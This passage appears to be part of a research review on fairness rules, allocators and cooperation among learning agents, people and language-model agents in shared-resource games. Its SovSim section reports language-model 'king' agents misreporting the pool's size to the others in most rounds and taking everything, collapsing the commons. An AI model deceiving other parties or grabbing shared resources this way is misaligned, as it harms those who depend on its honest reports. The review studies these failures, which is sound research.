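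When several agents learn at once, the best strategy for each can change as the others learn, as with the Q-learning programs that can cycle. Suppose an agent learns that harvesting slowly works well because its neighbours also harvest slowly. If the neighbours then speed up, they leave less for the agent, and what it learned is out of date. Its response changes the situation for the neighbours in turn, and the non-convergence theorems show that these adjustments may never end.

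A training failure, in which the agents never learn good behaviour, is different from an instability of the trained system. In an instability, the agents learn good behaviour and then stop learning, but the system later breaks down, perhaps because it runs for longer than it did in training.

### A penalty for inequality

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave learning agents a penalty for inequality. They adapted it from a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games. An agent *i* in a group of *N* earns *r*ᵢ but learns to maximize

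*U*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ, 0) − β/(*N* − 1) · Σ max(*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ, 0)

The first sum adds up how far the agent is behind everyone who earns more, and the second how far it is ahead of everyone who earns less. Dividing by *N* − 1 keeps the penalty from growing with the size of the group. The weight α sets how much the agent dislikes being behind, which resembles envy, and β sets how much it dislikes being ahead, which resembles guilt. Agents in these games earn rewards at different moments, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards count for less over time.

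Suppose three agents earn 10, 6 and 2, with α = 5 and β = 0.05, the values that gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results. The middle agent earns 4 less than the top agent, which lowers its utility by 5/2 × 4 = 10. It also earns 4 more than the bottom agent, which lowers its utility by a further 0.05/2 × 4 = 0.1. Its utility is therefore 6 − 10 − 0.1 = −4.1.

With these weights, an "inequity-averse" agent can raise its own utility by making the group both poorer and less equal. In the games that Hughes and colleagues used, an agent can pay 1 to fine another agent 50. If the middle agent fines the leader, the three earnings become −40, 5 and 2. The middle agent now earns the most, and being ahead lowers its utility by only 1.2, so its utility rises to 3.8. The group's total earnings fall from 18 to −33, and the largest gap between two agents grows from 8 to 45.

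### One averse agent among five

Hughes and colleagues tested the penalty in two games with five agents each. In Harvest, agents pick apples, which grow back faster when more apples remain nearby and never grow back once the agents have picked a patch clean. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river, which earns no reward. Both games are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by not cooperating although all would do better if all cooperated. Agents trained without the penalty did badly in both games.

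In Harvest, a single agent with a strong aversion to being behind made the harvest sustainable. It fined agents that picked too much, and they learned to hold back. In Cleanup, an aversion to being ahead helped, but an aversion to being behind did not. When all five agents were averse to being ahead, two of them regularly cleaned the river. Hughes and colleagues describe these "guilty" agents as quite exploitable, because the method works only if a large share of the group has the same aversion.

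Fines improved the outcome in Harvest but used up a huge amount of the group's reward. The improvement disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalty so that it no longer coincided with the overharvesting, much as delay undermines a correction in feedback theory.

The Harvest result is good evidence that one agent reacting to a gap in rewards can help a whole group. However, all five agents had the same abilities and earned the same reward per apple, so an agent that pulled ahead had usually picked too many apples. This made the gap a fairly reliable sign of misconduct.

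### When the gap has an innocent cause

In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) removed this symmetry. They used Harvest with ten agents and a game called Coins with two. In the standard version of Coins, an agent earns 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Their version of Harvest has no fines, but agents can "zap" each other, which removes the target from the game for 25 steps.

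Demir and colleagues created two unequal versions of each game. In the first, some agents earn 0.5 per item and others 1.5, and the penalties in Coins change in proportion. In the second, rewards are equal but actions have unequal effects. Half the agents in Harvest can zap over a wider area. In Coins, when one particular agent takes the other's coin, only coins of that agent's own colour appear for the next 25 steps.

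They compared plain learners with two fairness rules that use raw rewards. One is the inequity-aversion penalty. The other, social value orientation, penalizes an agent when the ratio between the others' average reward and its own moves away from a target, which here was equality. They also tested a repaired version of each rule. Every result is an average over ten trials:

| Game | No fairness rule | Raw rewards | Repaired rules |
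|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | Agents take every coin; average return falls to zero | Inequity aversion brings some cooperation, value orientation little | Agents cooperate much more; with inequity aversion they take only their own coins |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | Overharvesting; low-reward agents zap more | With inequity aversion, low-reward agents stop moving; with value orientation, high-reward agents are out of play more | Both types cooperate, and the gap in time out of play disappears |
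| Coins, unequal effects | Both agents are selfish | More cooperation | Cooperation develops faster |
| Harvest, unequal effects | Frequent zapping | Inequity aversion raises returns but widens the gap between types | The gap disappears |

The raw rules were often better than no rule. They failed most clearly in Harvest with unequal rewards, where an agent could raise its utility by zapping another that had cooperated. Suppose a low-reward and a high-reward agent each pick four apples, a sustainable number, and earn 2 and 6 respectively. With α = 3, the value Demir and colleagues used in Harvest, the low-reward agent's utility is 2 − 3 × 4 = −10, even though both agents cooperated fully. If it zaps the other agent, which then picks only two apples and earns 3, its utility rises to 2 − 3 × 1 = −1.

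The low-reward agent could also catch up by picking 12 apples, but that would be overharvesting, so both of its ways of closing the gap are forms of defection. The high-reward agent could close the gap by picking less, but with β = 0.05 the penalty for its lead is only 0.2, so it has almost no reason to.

The evidence for such targeted zapping is indirect. Under social value orientation, both types zapped equally often, but high-reward agents spent more time out of the game, so Demir and colleagues infer that low-reward agents were aiming at them. Inequity aversion failed in a different way. The penalties for being behind were so heavy that low-reward agents stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples.

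### Three repairs

The first repair scores each agent against its own record. The score is the agent's current running total minus its lowest total so far, divided by the difference between its highest and lowest totals, so it ranges from 0 to 1. In the Harvest example, suppose the low-reward agent's total has ranged from 0 to 3 and the high-reward agent's from 0 to 9. Their current totals of 2 and 6 both give a score of 0.67, so there is no gap for zapping to close.

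Demir and colleagues illustrate the same point with two prisoners, one of whom gets five extra years for an earlier conviction. If this prisoner betrays a partner who stays silent, the betrayer serves five years and the partner serves three. A rule that equalized sentences would therefore favour the betrayer, whose sentence is longer. But if each sentence is scored against the range that prisoner could have received, the betrayer gets 1, the best possible score, and the partner gets 0, the worst.

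The repaired rule also no longer pushes the parties' raw earnings closer together, so it would not suit a designer who wants to help the poorest party catch up. A party that has never earned more than 2 gets a perfect score when it earns 2, however much the others earn.

The second repair multiplies the penalty by a weight for each agent, so that agents with more influence face a stricter standard. For inequity aversion in Harvest, Demir and colleagues set the weights by hand, at 6 for high-reward agents and 4 for low-reward agents. In the version of Coins with unequal effects, the agent with special power over which coins appear had a lower weight (8) than the ordinary agent (13.5), so the weights seem to reflect tuning more than a general measure of influence.

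With the third repair, agents no longer need to know everyone's rewards. Each agent observes the scores of agents within its view and gets the most recent available estimates of the others' scores from those neighbours. These estimates can be out of date, but their average age soon fell to a low level during training.

Demir and colleagues tested the three repairs only as a package, so the contribution of each is uncertain. In Coins, both agents can see the entire board, so the local estimates can't explain the improvement there, and it must come from the new scores, the weights or both. The weights also make the penalty several times stronger than in the raw rules, though it applies to scores on a different scale, so part of the improvement may come from a better-chosen gain.

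### Fairness goals that do not reward levelling down

A fairness rule can favour the worst-off without giving anyone a reason to harm the leader. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trained agents to maximize the sum of the logarithms of everyone's expected returns, a goal called proportional fairness. Raising a return from 2 to 3 adds 0.41 to this sum, while raising one from 10 to 11 adds 0.10, so an equal gain adds most when it goes to the poorest agent. Taking something from the leader without giving it to anyone always lowers the sum.

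In Cleanup with seven agents, groups with the fair goal collected about 120 apples per episode by the end of training, while groups that maximized total reward collected about 40. Only two agents in the reward-maximizing groups learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient was near 0.8 (0 is perfect equality, and a value close to 1 means one party has nearly everything). With the fair goal, all seven agents collected similar amounts.

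Fairness probably explains only part of the threefold difference. In Kim and Sycara's (2025) *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, agents trained on the group's average return in Cleanup earned about as much on average as agents trained with a fairness method. The weak result for total reward in the seven-agent experiment may therefore depend on how Xu and colleagues trained their agents. They also found that agents did best when they weighted others' returns at 0.7 relative to their own, and worst at full weight. A second training method was very noisy, with several steep drops, and neither method has a proof of convergence.

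Kim and Sycara's method applies only when a change that would help an agent would hurt the group, or the reverse. It then improves whichever is doing worse, the agent or the group, and removes the part of the change that would harm the other. They prove that the agent's return and the group average converge if such conflicts keep occurring, but acknowledge that they may not in practice.

This version of Coins makes it easy to calculate how much full equality lowers the agents' total score. On average, 15 of every 16 coins are green and one is red. If each agent takes only its own colour, the green agent earns 15 and the red agent 1, for a total of 16. Each green coin the red agent takes adds 1 to its own score and subtracts 3 from the green agent's. The two are equal when the red agent takes 3.5 green coins, which leaves each with 4.5, for a total of 9.

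Equality can also mean that everyone does badly. In Kim and Sycara's Harvest simulations, plain inequity aversion had the lowest Gini coefficient of the seven methods, 0.087, but the agents earned little. In Cleanup, the same method failed to teach the agents to cooperate, and its Gini coefficient was 0.536.

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, found that fairness preferences worked better when combined with direct concern for others' rewards. In a hard version of Cleanup with two agents, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs with this combination, but in only two of ten with inequity aversion. Stronger fairness preferences divided the cleaning more evenly but did not change the total much, whereas altruism increased the total. This suggests that a rule that only measures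 gaps between agents may not reliably lead them to do work that benefits the whole group.

### An allocator that controls the common pool

An allocator can have far more power than any agent in these games. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, simulated a network of 50 players, each at the centre of a local pool shared with its neighbours. Players who cooperate contribute to the pools around them, the pools grow by 50 percent up to a limit, and an allocator divides the result. The players adapt by tending to imitate neighbours who are doing better, rather than by reinforcement learning.

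Equal division caused both cooperation and resources to fall to nearly zero. In a pool with five members, each unit that a player contributes grows to 1.5 and comes back as 0.3 for every member. The contributor loses 0.7, while a neighbour who contributes nothing gains 0.3, and others copy the neighbour. In three of the four types of network, the Gini coefficient also fell to nearly zero because everyone was equally poor, so a balancing agent that measured only inequality would have recorded the collapse as a success.

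Dividing each pool in proportion to contributions kept about half of the players cooperating, but the Gini coefficient rose to about 0.65. Players who contributed nothing received nothing, and once their resources fell below the minimum needed to contribute, they could never cooperate again.

Oin and colleagues then trained an allocator to maximize the players' average resources. On networks where a few players have many links, it brought cooperation to nearly 100 percent after 200 steps, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.3. Training it was difficult, because bad early decisions could push the players into a state with little cooperation from which they rarely recovered. The researchers therefore let simple rules, called teachers, control some of the training episodes. In some versions they also rewarded the allocator for imitating the teachers during the first half of training. A run was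 successful if cooperation exceeded 90 percent:

| Teachers | Imitation | Successful runs | Average cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0 of 8 | 5% |
| Equal, proportional and mixed | No | 0 of 8 | 24% |
| Equal and proportional | Yes | 0 of 8 | 61% |
| Equal, proportional and mixed | Yes | 7 of 8 | 94% |

In the runs without teachers, training failed. A different problem appeared after successful training, when Oin and colleagues ran the trained allocator on new networks for 20,000 steps, 100 times the length of a training episode. In two types of network, cooperation and resources rose at first but later declined, while inequality increased sharply. The allocator was no longer learning, so this was an instability of the trained system.

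Both the networks and the length of the run were new, so either could be the cause. But even on familiar networks of these two types, a few runs had started to do badly in the second half of the 200 steps. A developer who looked only at the average result after 200 steps could easily have missed the danger.

Oin and colleagues approximated the allocator's behaviour with a fixed formula, which did better over the long run. The formula depends on a neighbourhood's wealth and its central player's number of links. It lets players with few links keep more of their own pool, rewards contributions in the middle of the range, and divides more equally around well-connected players when resources are plentiful. Cooperation stayed high in all four types of network for the full 20,000 steps. On networks with a few well-connected players, the formula produced a Gini coefficient of 0.28, about the same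 as equal division would produce if everyone cooperated anyway.

A powerful allocator that follows a fixed rule can therefore lead to either collapse or lasting cooperation. Equal division failed here because it ignored who had contributed, and the better rule still rewarded most players for contributing.

### A planner that learns alongside its subjects

In an earlier paper, *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a strong planner together with the four or ten simulated workers it taxed. The workers gathered materials, traded and built houses. The planner set income tax rates and returned all the revenue to the workers in equal shares. It had no fixed balancing rule and learned whatever tax rates best served its goal, which in one version was equality multiplied by productivity.

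Training was unstable because the workers and the tax-setter learned at the same time, so the best choice for each kept changing as the other adapted. Each also tried random actions to learn, which made the other's results harder to interpret. Workers who had not yet learned to earn much could lose so much from effort and taxes that they stopped improving.

Zheng and colleagues solved this by phasing in the cost of labour first and taxes later. At first the tax rates were highly random, so that workers learned to respond to many different rates before the planner began to optimize. An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), limited the planner's power directly. It capped tax rates at 10 percent and raised the cap step by step to 100 percent, because high rates made learning unstable.

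The trained planner scored 12 percent higher than a standard tax formula from economics on equality times productivity with four workers, and 8.6 percent higher with ten. But high earners learned to move income between years to lower their taxes. For example, with a tax of 50 percent on income between 40 and 160 and zero on the rest, a worker who earns 150 in each of two years pays 110 in total, while one who earns 40 and then 260 pays 60. Such a schedule can make incomes swing from year to year even after training has settled.

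Taxes on the rich also had unexpected effects on the poor. When the rate in the second-highest bracket rose, the most skilled worker bought fewer materials. Prices fell, and the two least skilled workers earned less from their sales, although neither earned enough to pay that rate. *The AI Economist* captures such effects only if its simulation allows for them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking of tax systems depends on how one measures welfare and on workers responding only through the actions in the model.

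### How close this comes to a direct test

None of these studies puts one dominant agent with a fixed balancing rule among learning agents and varies that agent's power. The single averse agent in Harvest comes closest, but it had the same powers as the other four, and Hughes and colleagues did not vary them. The equal-division allocator in the network study had a fixed rule, but it always had complete control over the pools. *The AI Economist* varied a planner's power, but only as an aid to training, and the planner's policy also kept changing.

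A researcher could run a simple version of the missing experiment in Harvest by giving one agent a fixed instruction to fine whoever is furthest ahead, and raising the fine in steps from less than the value of an apple to 50 apples or more. Running the game for much longer after the other agents had stopped learning would distinguish failures in training from instability that develops later. The researcher would also need to record each agent's earnings step by step. Most results in this field are averages over whole episodes, which can show a collapse but would hide a cycle in which the agents take turns at being ahead.

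## Experiments with people and language models sharing resources

In the simulated common-pool networks, equal division drove cooperation to nearly zero among players who copied their more successful neighbours. People might respond more sensibly, since they can see a pool shrinking and hold back. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested this with 160 groups of four people who played online for money. Forty groups played under equal division, forty under a proportional rule, forty under a mixture of the two, and forty under an allocator that had learned its own method.

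### The pool and the allocation formula

The pool started at 200 units. In each round, the allocator divided it among the four players, who each chose how much of their share to keep and how much to return. Returned units grew by 40 percent and went back into the pool, which could not hold more than 200. A pool that fell to zero could not recover. Games lasted 40 rounds, but the players did not know this. They also could not talk to or punish one another.

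Three of the four methods come from one formula. Suppose the pool holds *R*, player *i* returned *c*ᵢ in the previous round, and all four players together returned *C*. Player *i* then receives

*e*ᵢ = *w* · *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) · *R* · *c*ᵢ/*C*

The mixing weight *w* sets how much the allocator ignores past behaviour. At *w* = 1, each player gets a quarter of the pool, and at *w* = 0, shares are proportional to what each player returned. The mixed rule uses *w* = 0.5. In the first round, all three rules divide the pool equally.

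These rules hand out the whole pool, so the next pool is 1.4 times whatever the players return, up to the limit of 200. To keep the pool level, players must return about 71 percent of what they receive (1/1.4) and can keep the other 29 percent. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same work, gave the growth rate *r* as 1.4, but its formula multiplies returns by 1 + *r*, which would mean a factor of 2.4 and a required return of only 42 percent. The published article corrects *r* to 0.4. A sample screen in the preprint also fits the factor of 1.4, since it shows a pool of 58.8 after four players received 50 units each and returned a total of 42.

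### What happened in the first experiment

| Method | Games with at least one player still active after 40 rounds | Games with all four active | Gini coefficient of what players kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (*w* = 1) | 5% | 5% | about 0.1 |
| Mixed (*w* = 0.5) | 30% | 30% | about 0.1 |
| Proportional (*w* = 0) | 60% | none | just under 0.4 |
| Learned allocator | 65% | 55% of the surviving games | just over 0.2 |

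Equal division failed in 38 of 40 groups. Its low Gini coefficient again mostly reflects shared poverty.

Players under the learned allocator kept about 150 percent more in total than those under the proportional rule. The allocator was less impressive at keeping everyone in the game. If Koster and colleagues mean that 55 percent of the surviving games still had all four players, that is about 14 of 40 games, compared with 12 under the mixed rule. If they mean 55 percent of all games, it is exactly 22. Either way, they found no clear difference between the learned allocator and the mixed rule in the average number of active players.

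### Free riding and poverty traps

Equal division encourages free riding, or benefiting from others' contributions without making any. As in the simulated networks, a player recovers only part of each returned unit in the next round, here a quarter of 1.4, or 0.35. A patient player could still come out ahead, because if the other three keep returning 71 percent, the extra units stay in circulation and the player recovers the whole unit within five rounds. That gain depends entirely on how much the others return. If everyone returns half, the pool shrinks by 30 percent a round and falls below 1 unit after 15 rounds.

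The formula also shows how equalizing weakens players' incentive to return units. While the pool is below its limit, returning one more unit raises a player's own next share by 1.4 × (1 − 0.75*w*). This is 0.35 under equal division, 0.875 under the mixed rule and 1.4 under the proportional rule. The player gains more in the next round than the unit it returned only if *w* is below about 0.38. The first experiment tested no fixed weight between 0 and 0.5, so a milder equalizing rule might have done better than the mixed one.

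The proportional rule removes free riding. Below the pool's limit, it gives each player exactly 1.4 times what that player returned, so the common pool works like four private accounts. The rule's weakness is the poverty trap, in which having too little prevents a player from earning more. A player who returns nothing in one round gets nothing in the next, so they have nothing to return and can never receive anything again.

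Players can also fall into the trap slowly. If a player returns 60 percent every round, their share shrinks by 16 percent each time, from 50 units to less than 1 after 23 rounds. The game accepted only whole units, so a player with less than 1 had to keep it and could not continue.

The limit on the pool makes this worse. Suppose three players return 71 percent of their 50 units and the fourth returns 90 percent. Their accounts would grow to 50, 50, 50 and 63, but the pool can hold only 200, so the proportional rule gives them about 47, 47, 47 and 59. The three end up with less than they started with, even though they returned enough to keep the pool from shrinking. In a typical game, several players dropped out early. The last remaining player has nobody to free ride on and good reason to look after the pool, which helps explain why 60 percent of these games lasted although none kept all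 four players.

### What the learned allocator did differently

Koster and colleagues first trained neural networks on 537 earlier games to imitate people. They then used reinforcement learning to train the allocator with these virtual players. Its reward was the total amount the players kept over 40 rounds and did not include equality.

The allocator favoured players who returned a lot when the pool was low, and divided more equally when it was nearly full. It also excluded players who returned too little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer so that they could start returning again. Under the proportional rule, a player who returns nothing once is excluded permanently, while under equal division no one is ever excluded.

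The allocator's offers were more closely related to what players returned in the same round than to what they returned in earlier rounds. Koster and colleagues take this as a sign that generous offers encouraged people to cooperate. They may be right, but a player who receives more can also return more without being more cooperative.

A neural network's policy is hard to explain to the people it governs, so the researchers looked for a simple rule with similar effects. They kept the original formula but let the weight depend on the pool:

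*w* = (*R*/200)²²

With such a high exponent, the rule is nearly proportional unless the pool is almost full. The weight is 1 at 200 units, 0.32 at 190, 0.10 at 180 and less than 0.01 at 160. A player who returned nothing in the last round would get 50 units from a full pool, 15 from a pool of 190 and about 0.3 from a pool of 160. The rule shuts out free riders while the pool is low and readmits them once it has recovered. In simulations, rules that readmitted players earlier did worse, because those players received shares too small to take part properly.

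### Testing the readable rule

In a second experiment, with 40 new groups per method, the readable rule and the learned allocator both produced more for the players than the proportional rule, with no clear difference between the two. The readable rule divided it more equally than either alternative. In a third experiment, with 80 groups per method, a retrained allocator produced somewhat more than the readable rule but again divided it less equally.

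Players clearly preferred the readable rule. They found it fairer and easier to understand, and would have chosen it for another game. Part of this preference may come from the instructions, which explained how the readable rule worked but described only the learned allocator's goal.

A fourth experiment tested whether the results would last as people gained experience. Groups played three games in a row with either the retrained allocator or the proportional rule. The amount players kept rose from the first game to the third with the allocator and fell with the proportional rule, even though the instructions for that rule explained that everyone could safely keep 29 percent.

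The readable rule can still produce cycles. Its weight changes steeply near the top of the pool's range, which amounts to a high gain. Suppose three players always return 80 percent and the fourth never returns anything. The pool could in principle stay at about 192 units, but any small deviation grows, so the pool keeps swinging between roughly 180 and 197, and the free rider's share between about 5 and 35. The free rider averages about 20 units a round, while the others keep about 11 each. Real players would probably not tolerate this for long, but the main results are again totals for whole games, which would not show such a cycle.

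This is the most direct evidence so far on how people respond to a powerful allocator with a fixed rule. One simple rule ruined nearly every group, while another did about as well as a trained neural network. But the allocator fully controlled the pool under every method, so the experiments do not show how much power a balancing agent needs before equal division becomes dangerous. The participants all came from the United Kingdom and the United States, and they could not take more than the allocator offered, whereas people who share a fishery or a forest often can.

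### A powerful agent inside the group

An AI agent could also be one of the parties using the pool. Borah (2026) studied this case in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* with a simulation called SovSim. Four copies of one language model share a pool worth $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each agent normally takes between $0 and $30 a round. Whatever remains then doubles, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. The group can therefore take $60 a round from a full pool without shrinking it.

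Borah tested eleven models, including GPT-5, o3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash, with five runs of each of four games. Taking all eleven models together gives these results:

| Game | What the powerful agent can do | Runs that lasted 12 rounds | Average rounds survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | There is none | 52 of 55 | 11.7 |
| Boss | Moves last and sees what the others took, but can take at most $30 | 36 of 55 | 9.5 |
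| King | Moves last and can take everything that is left | 15 of 55 | 5.0 |
| Misreporting king | Also tells the others how much is in the pool, truthfully or not | 7 of 55 | 3.7 |

The boss has the same limit as everyone else, so moving last with full information was enough to make the group less stable. The king's lack of a limit did more damage. GPT-5 runs always lasted all 12 rounds with a boss but an average of 3.8 with a king. In the six models Borah analysed most closely, kings misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Their misreporting did not clearly reduce how long the pool lasted any further, but it made payoffs less equal.

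The kings mostly harmed themselves too. In each round, an agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what is left. A king who finds $75 in the pool earns 25 by taking it all and 18.75 by taking nothing. Taking everything therefore earns only 6.25 more that round, and it destroys a pool that would otherwise have been full again in the next round. With GPT-4o-mini, the four agents together earned an average of 42 in the king game, compared with 1,032 in the equal game.

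Lack of understanding does not seem to be the main cause. GPT-4o-mini answered every test question about sustainable amounts correctly, but the pool collapsed in the first round of all five of its king games. The word "king" did not seem to matter either, since the results hardly changed when Borah replaced the role names with neutral labels for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

The game is based on a 2011 experiment in which Cox, Ostrom and Walker had groups of people play a single round. According to Borah, the 19 human kings took $18.16 on average. In the first round of SovSim, kings played by GPT-4o took $17.40 and those played by GPT-4o-mini took $72.60. Both models kept the pool going in every game among equals, so how a model behaved in those games was a poor guide to how it behaved as king.

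No agent in SovSim follows a balancing rule. Each tries to maximize its own payoff, so the results show only that groups with unequal power are fragile. But a hypothetical case shows how a king with such a rule could destroy the pool. Suppose the other three agents each take $18 a round and the king always takes the same amount as they do. Together they take $72 a round, and the pool falls from $120 to $96, then to $48, and collapses in the third round. If the king instead took $6 or less, the shares would be unequal, but the pool would be full again every round.

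The king's restraint also has limits, because the king cannot put money back. If the other three each take $30 from a full pool, only $30 remains and the next pool is $60. They can take all $60 in the following round, whatever the king does.

### Agents competing for limited capacity

Many agents will have to share electricity, bandwidth or computing power with nobody in charge. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tested a small version of this problem in 43 runs of 30 to 100 rounds. In each round, three or four agents separately decided whether to request one unit, and the system overloaded if the requests exceeded its capacity of 1 or 2. An agent gained a point if it requested a unit and the system did not overload, or if it held back and the system did. Otherwise it lost a point.

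With four agents and a capacity of 2, Mori and Johnson compared larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) with smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku). The larger models overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8 percent. Agents that tossed coins would have overloaded it in 31.25 percent. The models' assigned personalities and sources of randomness also varied between runs, so Mori and Johnson caution that size may not explain the whole difference.

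The coin-toss benchmark is also demanding, because the scoring does not reward agents for protecting the system. In the Nash equilibrium where all four agents randomize identically, each requests a unit about 65 percent of the time, and the system overloads in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models were therefore close to the result of self-interested play, and only the larger ones were clearly worse.

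Some groups had an instruction that resembles a balancing rule. It told each agent that it was "contrarian by nature" and liked to do the opposite of what it expected most people to do. Groups of three competed for a single unit:

| Instruction to all three agents | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Be cautious and avoid crowds | 25% |
| Do the opposite of the majority | 70% |
| Expect recent patterns to continue | 81% |
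| Be optimistic that there will be room | 89% |

The system would be overloaded in 26 percent of rounds if each agent made a request at random a third of the time, and in 50 percent if each tossed a coin. Mori and Johnson found that the agents' choices were almost uncorrelated, whereas contrarians who all reasoned alike would request together and then hold back together, like the powers that keep switching alliances in unison. Three independent agents that each made a request 64 percent of the time would also produce overload in 70 percent of rounds, so the contrarians may just have asked too often. Mori and Johnson suggest that after crowded rounds, these agents made requests because they expected others to stay away. The instruction was much looser than a fixed rule based on a measured gap, because it left the agents to forecast the crowd themselves.

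Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested seven agents built on small models of 124 to 410 million parameters, at capacities from 1 to 6. Each combination had 20 runs of 500 rounds. The models forecast demand from recent figures, and each agent had an adjustable tendency to follow or oppose its forecast. In some versions the agents learned by changing this tendency, and in one they also formed groups with agents that had similar tendencies.

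The benchmark was a fixed rule under which each agent requests a unit with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the number of agents. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, this rule caused the least overload, and diverse agents that learned caused more. Above that point, learning brought overload close to zero. The fixed rule still overloads the system in 36 percent of rounds at a capacity of 5, because it makes average demand equal to capacity.

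Overload is an incomplete measure of performance, because agents that formed groups avoided it partly by leaving capacity unused. They made only three or four requests on average, even when capacity was higher.

Grouping helped when capacity was scarce because it limited how many agents moved together. The agents usually split into groups of three, three and one. The sum of squared group sizes indicates how widely demand can swing. It is 9 + 9 + 1 = 19 if each group acts as a unit, compared with 49 if all seven agents act together. Johnson programmed the grouping as a separate layer, so the result does not show that agents would form such groups without it.

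The rule that did best under scarcity gives each agent a fixed probability of using the resource. It is not a balancing rule, because it does not measure a gap or respond to anything, so it cannot cycle. However, setting that probability correctly requires knowing the capacity and the number of agents, and agents would overload the system more often if new ones joined without everyone lowering their probability.

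### A sudden switch from fair to selfish play

Some language models keep payoffs roughly equal without a rule that tells them to. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Gemini Pro play two repeated games, one about bidding for a shared resource and one about production. In the production game, two agents choose quantities *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the price of each unit equals the total quantity. Agent *i* earns

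π*ᵢ* = *b*ᵢ*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

where *b*ᵢ is the value of a unit to that agent. If both values are 15, the Nash equilibrium is 5 units each, which earns each agent 25. If both cut back to 3.75, each earns 28.1.

In one run the agents began at 5, then one cut back and the other followed, and they reached 3.75 in the fifth round. When the researchers then raised the opponent's quantity to 5.625, the agent raised its own to 5. It returned to 3.75 after the opponent dropped to 2.5. Near the end of the game, with little future cooperation left to protect, it began acting selfishly.

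The researchers then made the agents' values unequal. When the difference was small, the agents still matched each other, although at least one could have earned more by doing otherwise. When the difference was large, each chose what was best for itself. Fairness dropped suddenly, but Yao and colleagues do not report how large the difference was when this happened.

They explain the switch with a tolerance threshold. In their model, an agent dislikes producing a different quantity from its opponent, but only while the payoff it gives up by matching is below some fixed amount. An agent with value *b* gives up ((*b* − 3*x*)/2)² by matching an opponent that produces *x*. If the opponent produces 3.75, the agent gives up 3.5 with a value of 15, 19 with a value of 20, and 47 with a value of 25. The loss rises smoothly, but the agent's behaviour changes abruptly when the loss passes the threshold.

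The model fits the reported behaviour, but the evidence for it is thin. Yao and colleagues built it from the agents' stated reasoning and the same experiments it explains. Each observed choice gives only one equation, but the model has two unknowns, how much the agent cares about the opponent's payoff and how much it dislikes a difference in quantities, so they often had to assume one to calculate the other.

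The prompts also encouraged cooperation. In the bidding game, one prompt explained that low bids would benefit everyone and told the agent to match low bids and punish exploitation. Agents instructed to consider only the current round moved to the Nash equilibrium instead. When a prompt did not mention how long the game would last, the agents seemed to alternate at random between short-term and long-term play, which made the game unstable.

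This experiment suggests a risk in relying on a language model's own sense of fairness instead of an explicit rule, though it involves no fixed balancing rule and no dominant agent. An agent with this kind of tolerance threshold would close small gaps but stop helping once a gap became large, which is the reverse of how an agent with a dead band behaves.

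## Automated rebalancing in markets and networks

Investment funds have traded to restore fixed proportions for decades, and their counterparties respond to those trades. Whether such a rule calms or destabilizes a market depends first on which proportion the fund restores.

A fund that aims to keep 60 percent of its value in shares starts with 60 in shares and 40 in bonds. If shares rise by 10 percent, it has 66 in shares out of a total of 106. Its target is now 60 percent of 106, or 63.6, so it sells 2.4 of shares. The fund sells after a rise and buys after a fall, so its trades push the price back towards where it was.

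A leveraged fund promises a multiple of the daily return on a share or an index. With assets of 100 and a multiple of 2, it needs an exposure of 200, which it gets through borrowing or derivatives. If the index rises by 10 percent, the exposure grows to 220 and the assets to 120. The target is now 240, so the fund has to buy 20. It buys after a rise and sells after a fall, which pushes the price further in the same direction.

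One formula covers both funds. Call the assets *A*, the multiple *L* and the day's return *r*. The assets become *A*(1 + *Lr*), so the target exposure is *LA*(1 + *Lr*), while the actual exposure is *LA*(1 + *r*). The fund trades the difference:

trade = *L*(*L* − 1) · *A* · *r*

The fund with 60 percent in shares has a multiple of 0.6, and 0.6 × (−0.4) × 100 × 0.1 = −2.4. The table applies the formula to funds with assets of 100 after a rise of 10 percent:

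| Multiple *L* | *L*(*L* − 1) | Trade |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 6 | buys 60 |
| −1 | 2 | buys 20 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | sells 2.4 |
| 1 | 0 | none |
| 2 | 2 | buys 20 |
| 3 | 6 | buys 60 |

Funds with negative multiples are inverse funds, which gain when the index falls. A fund with a multiple of −1 and assets of 100 has an exposure of −100. After the 10% rise, it has assets of 90 and an exposure of −110, so it must buy 20 to bring its exposure to −90. Funds that bet on falling prices therefore buy after a rise, as do leveraged funds that bet on rising prices, so their trades don't cancel out.

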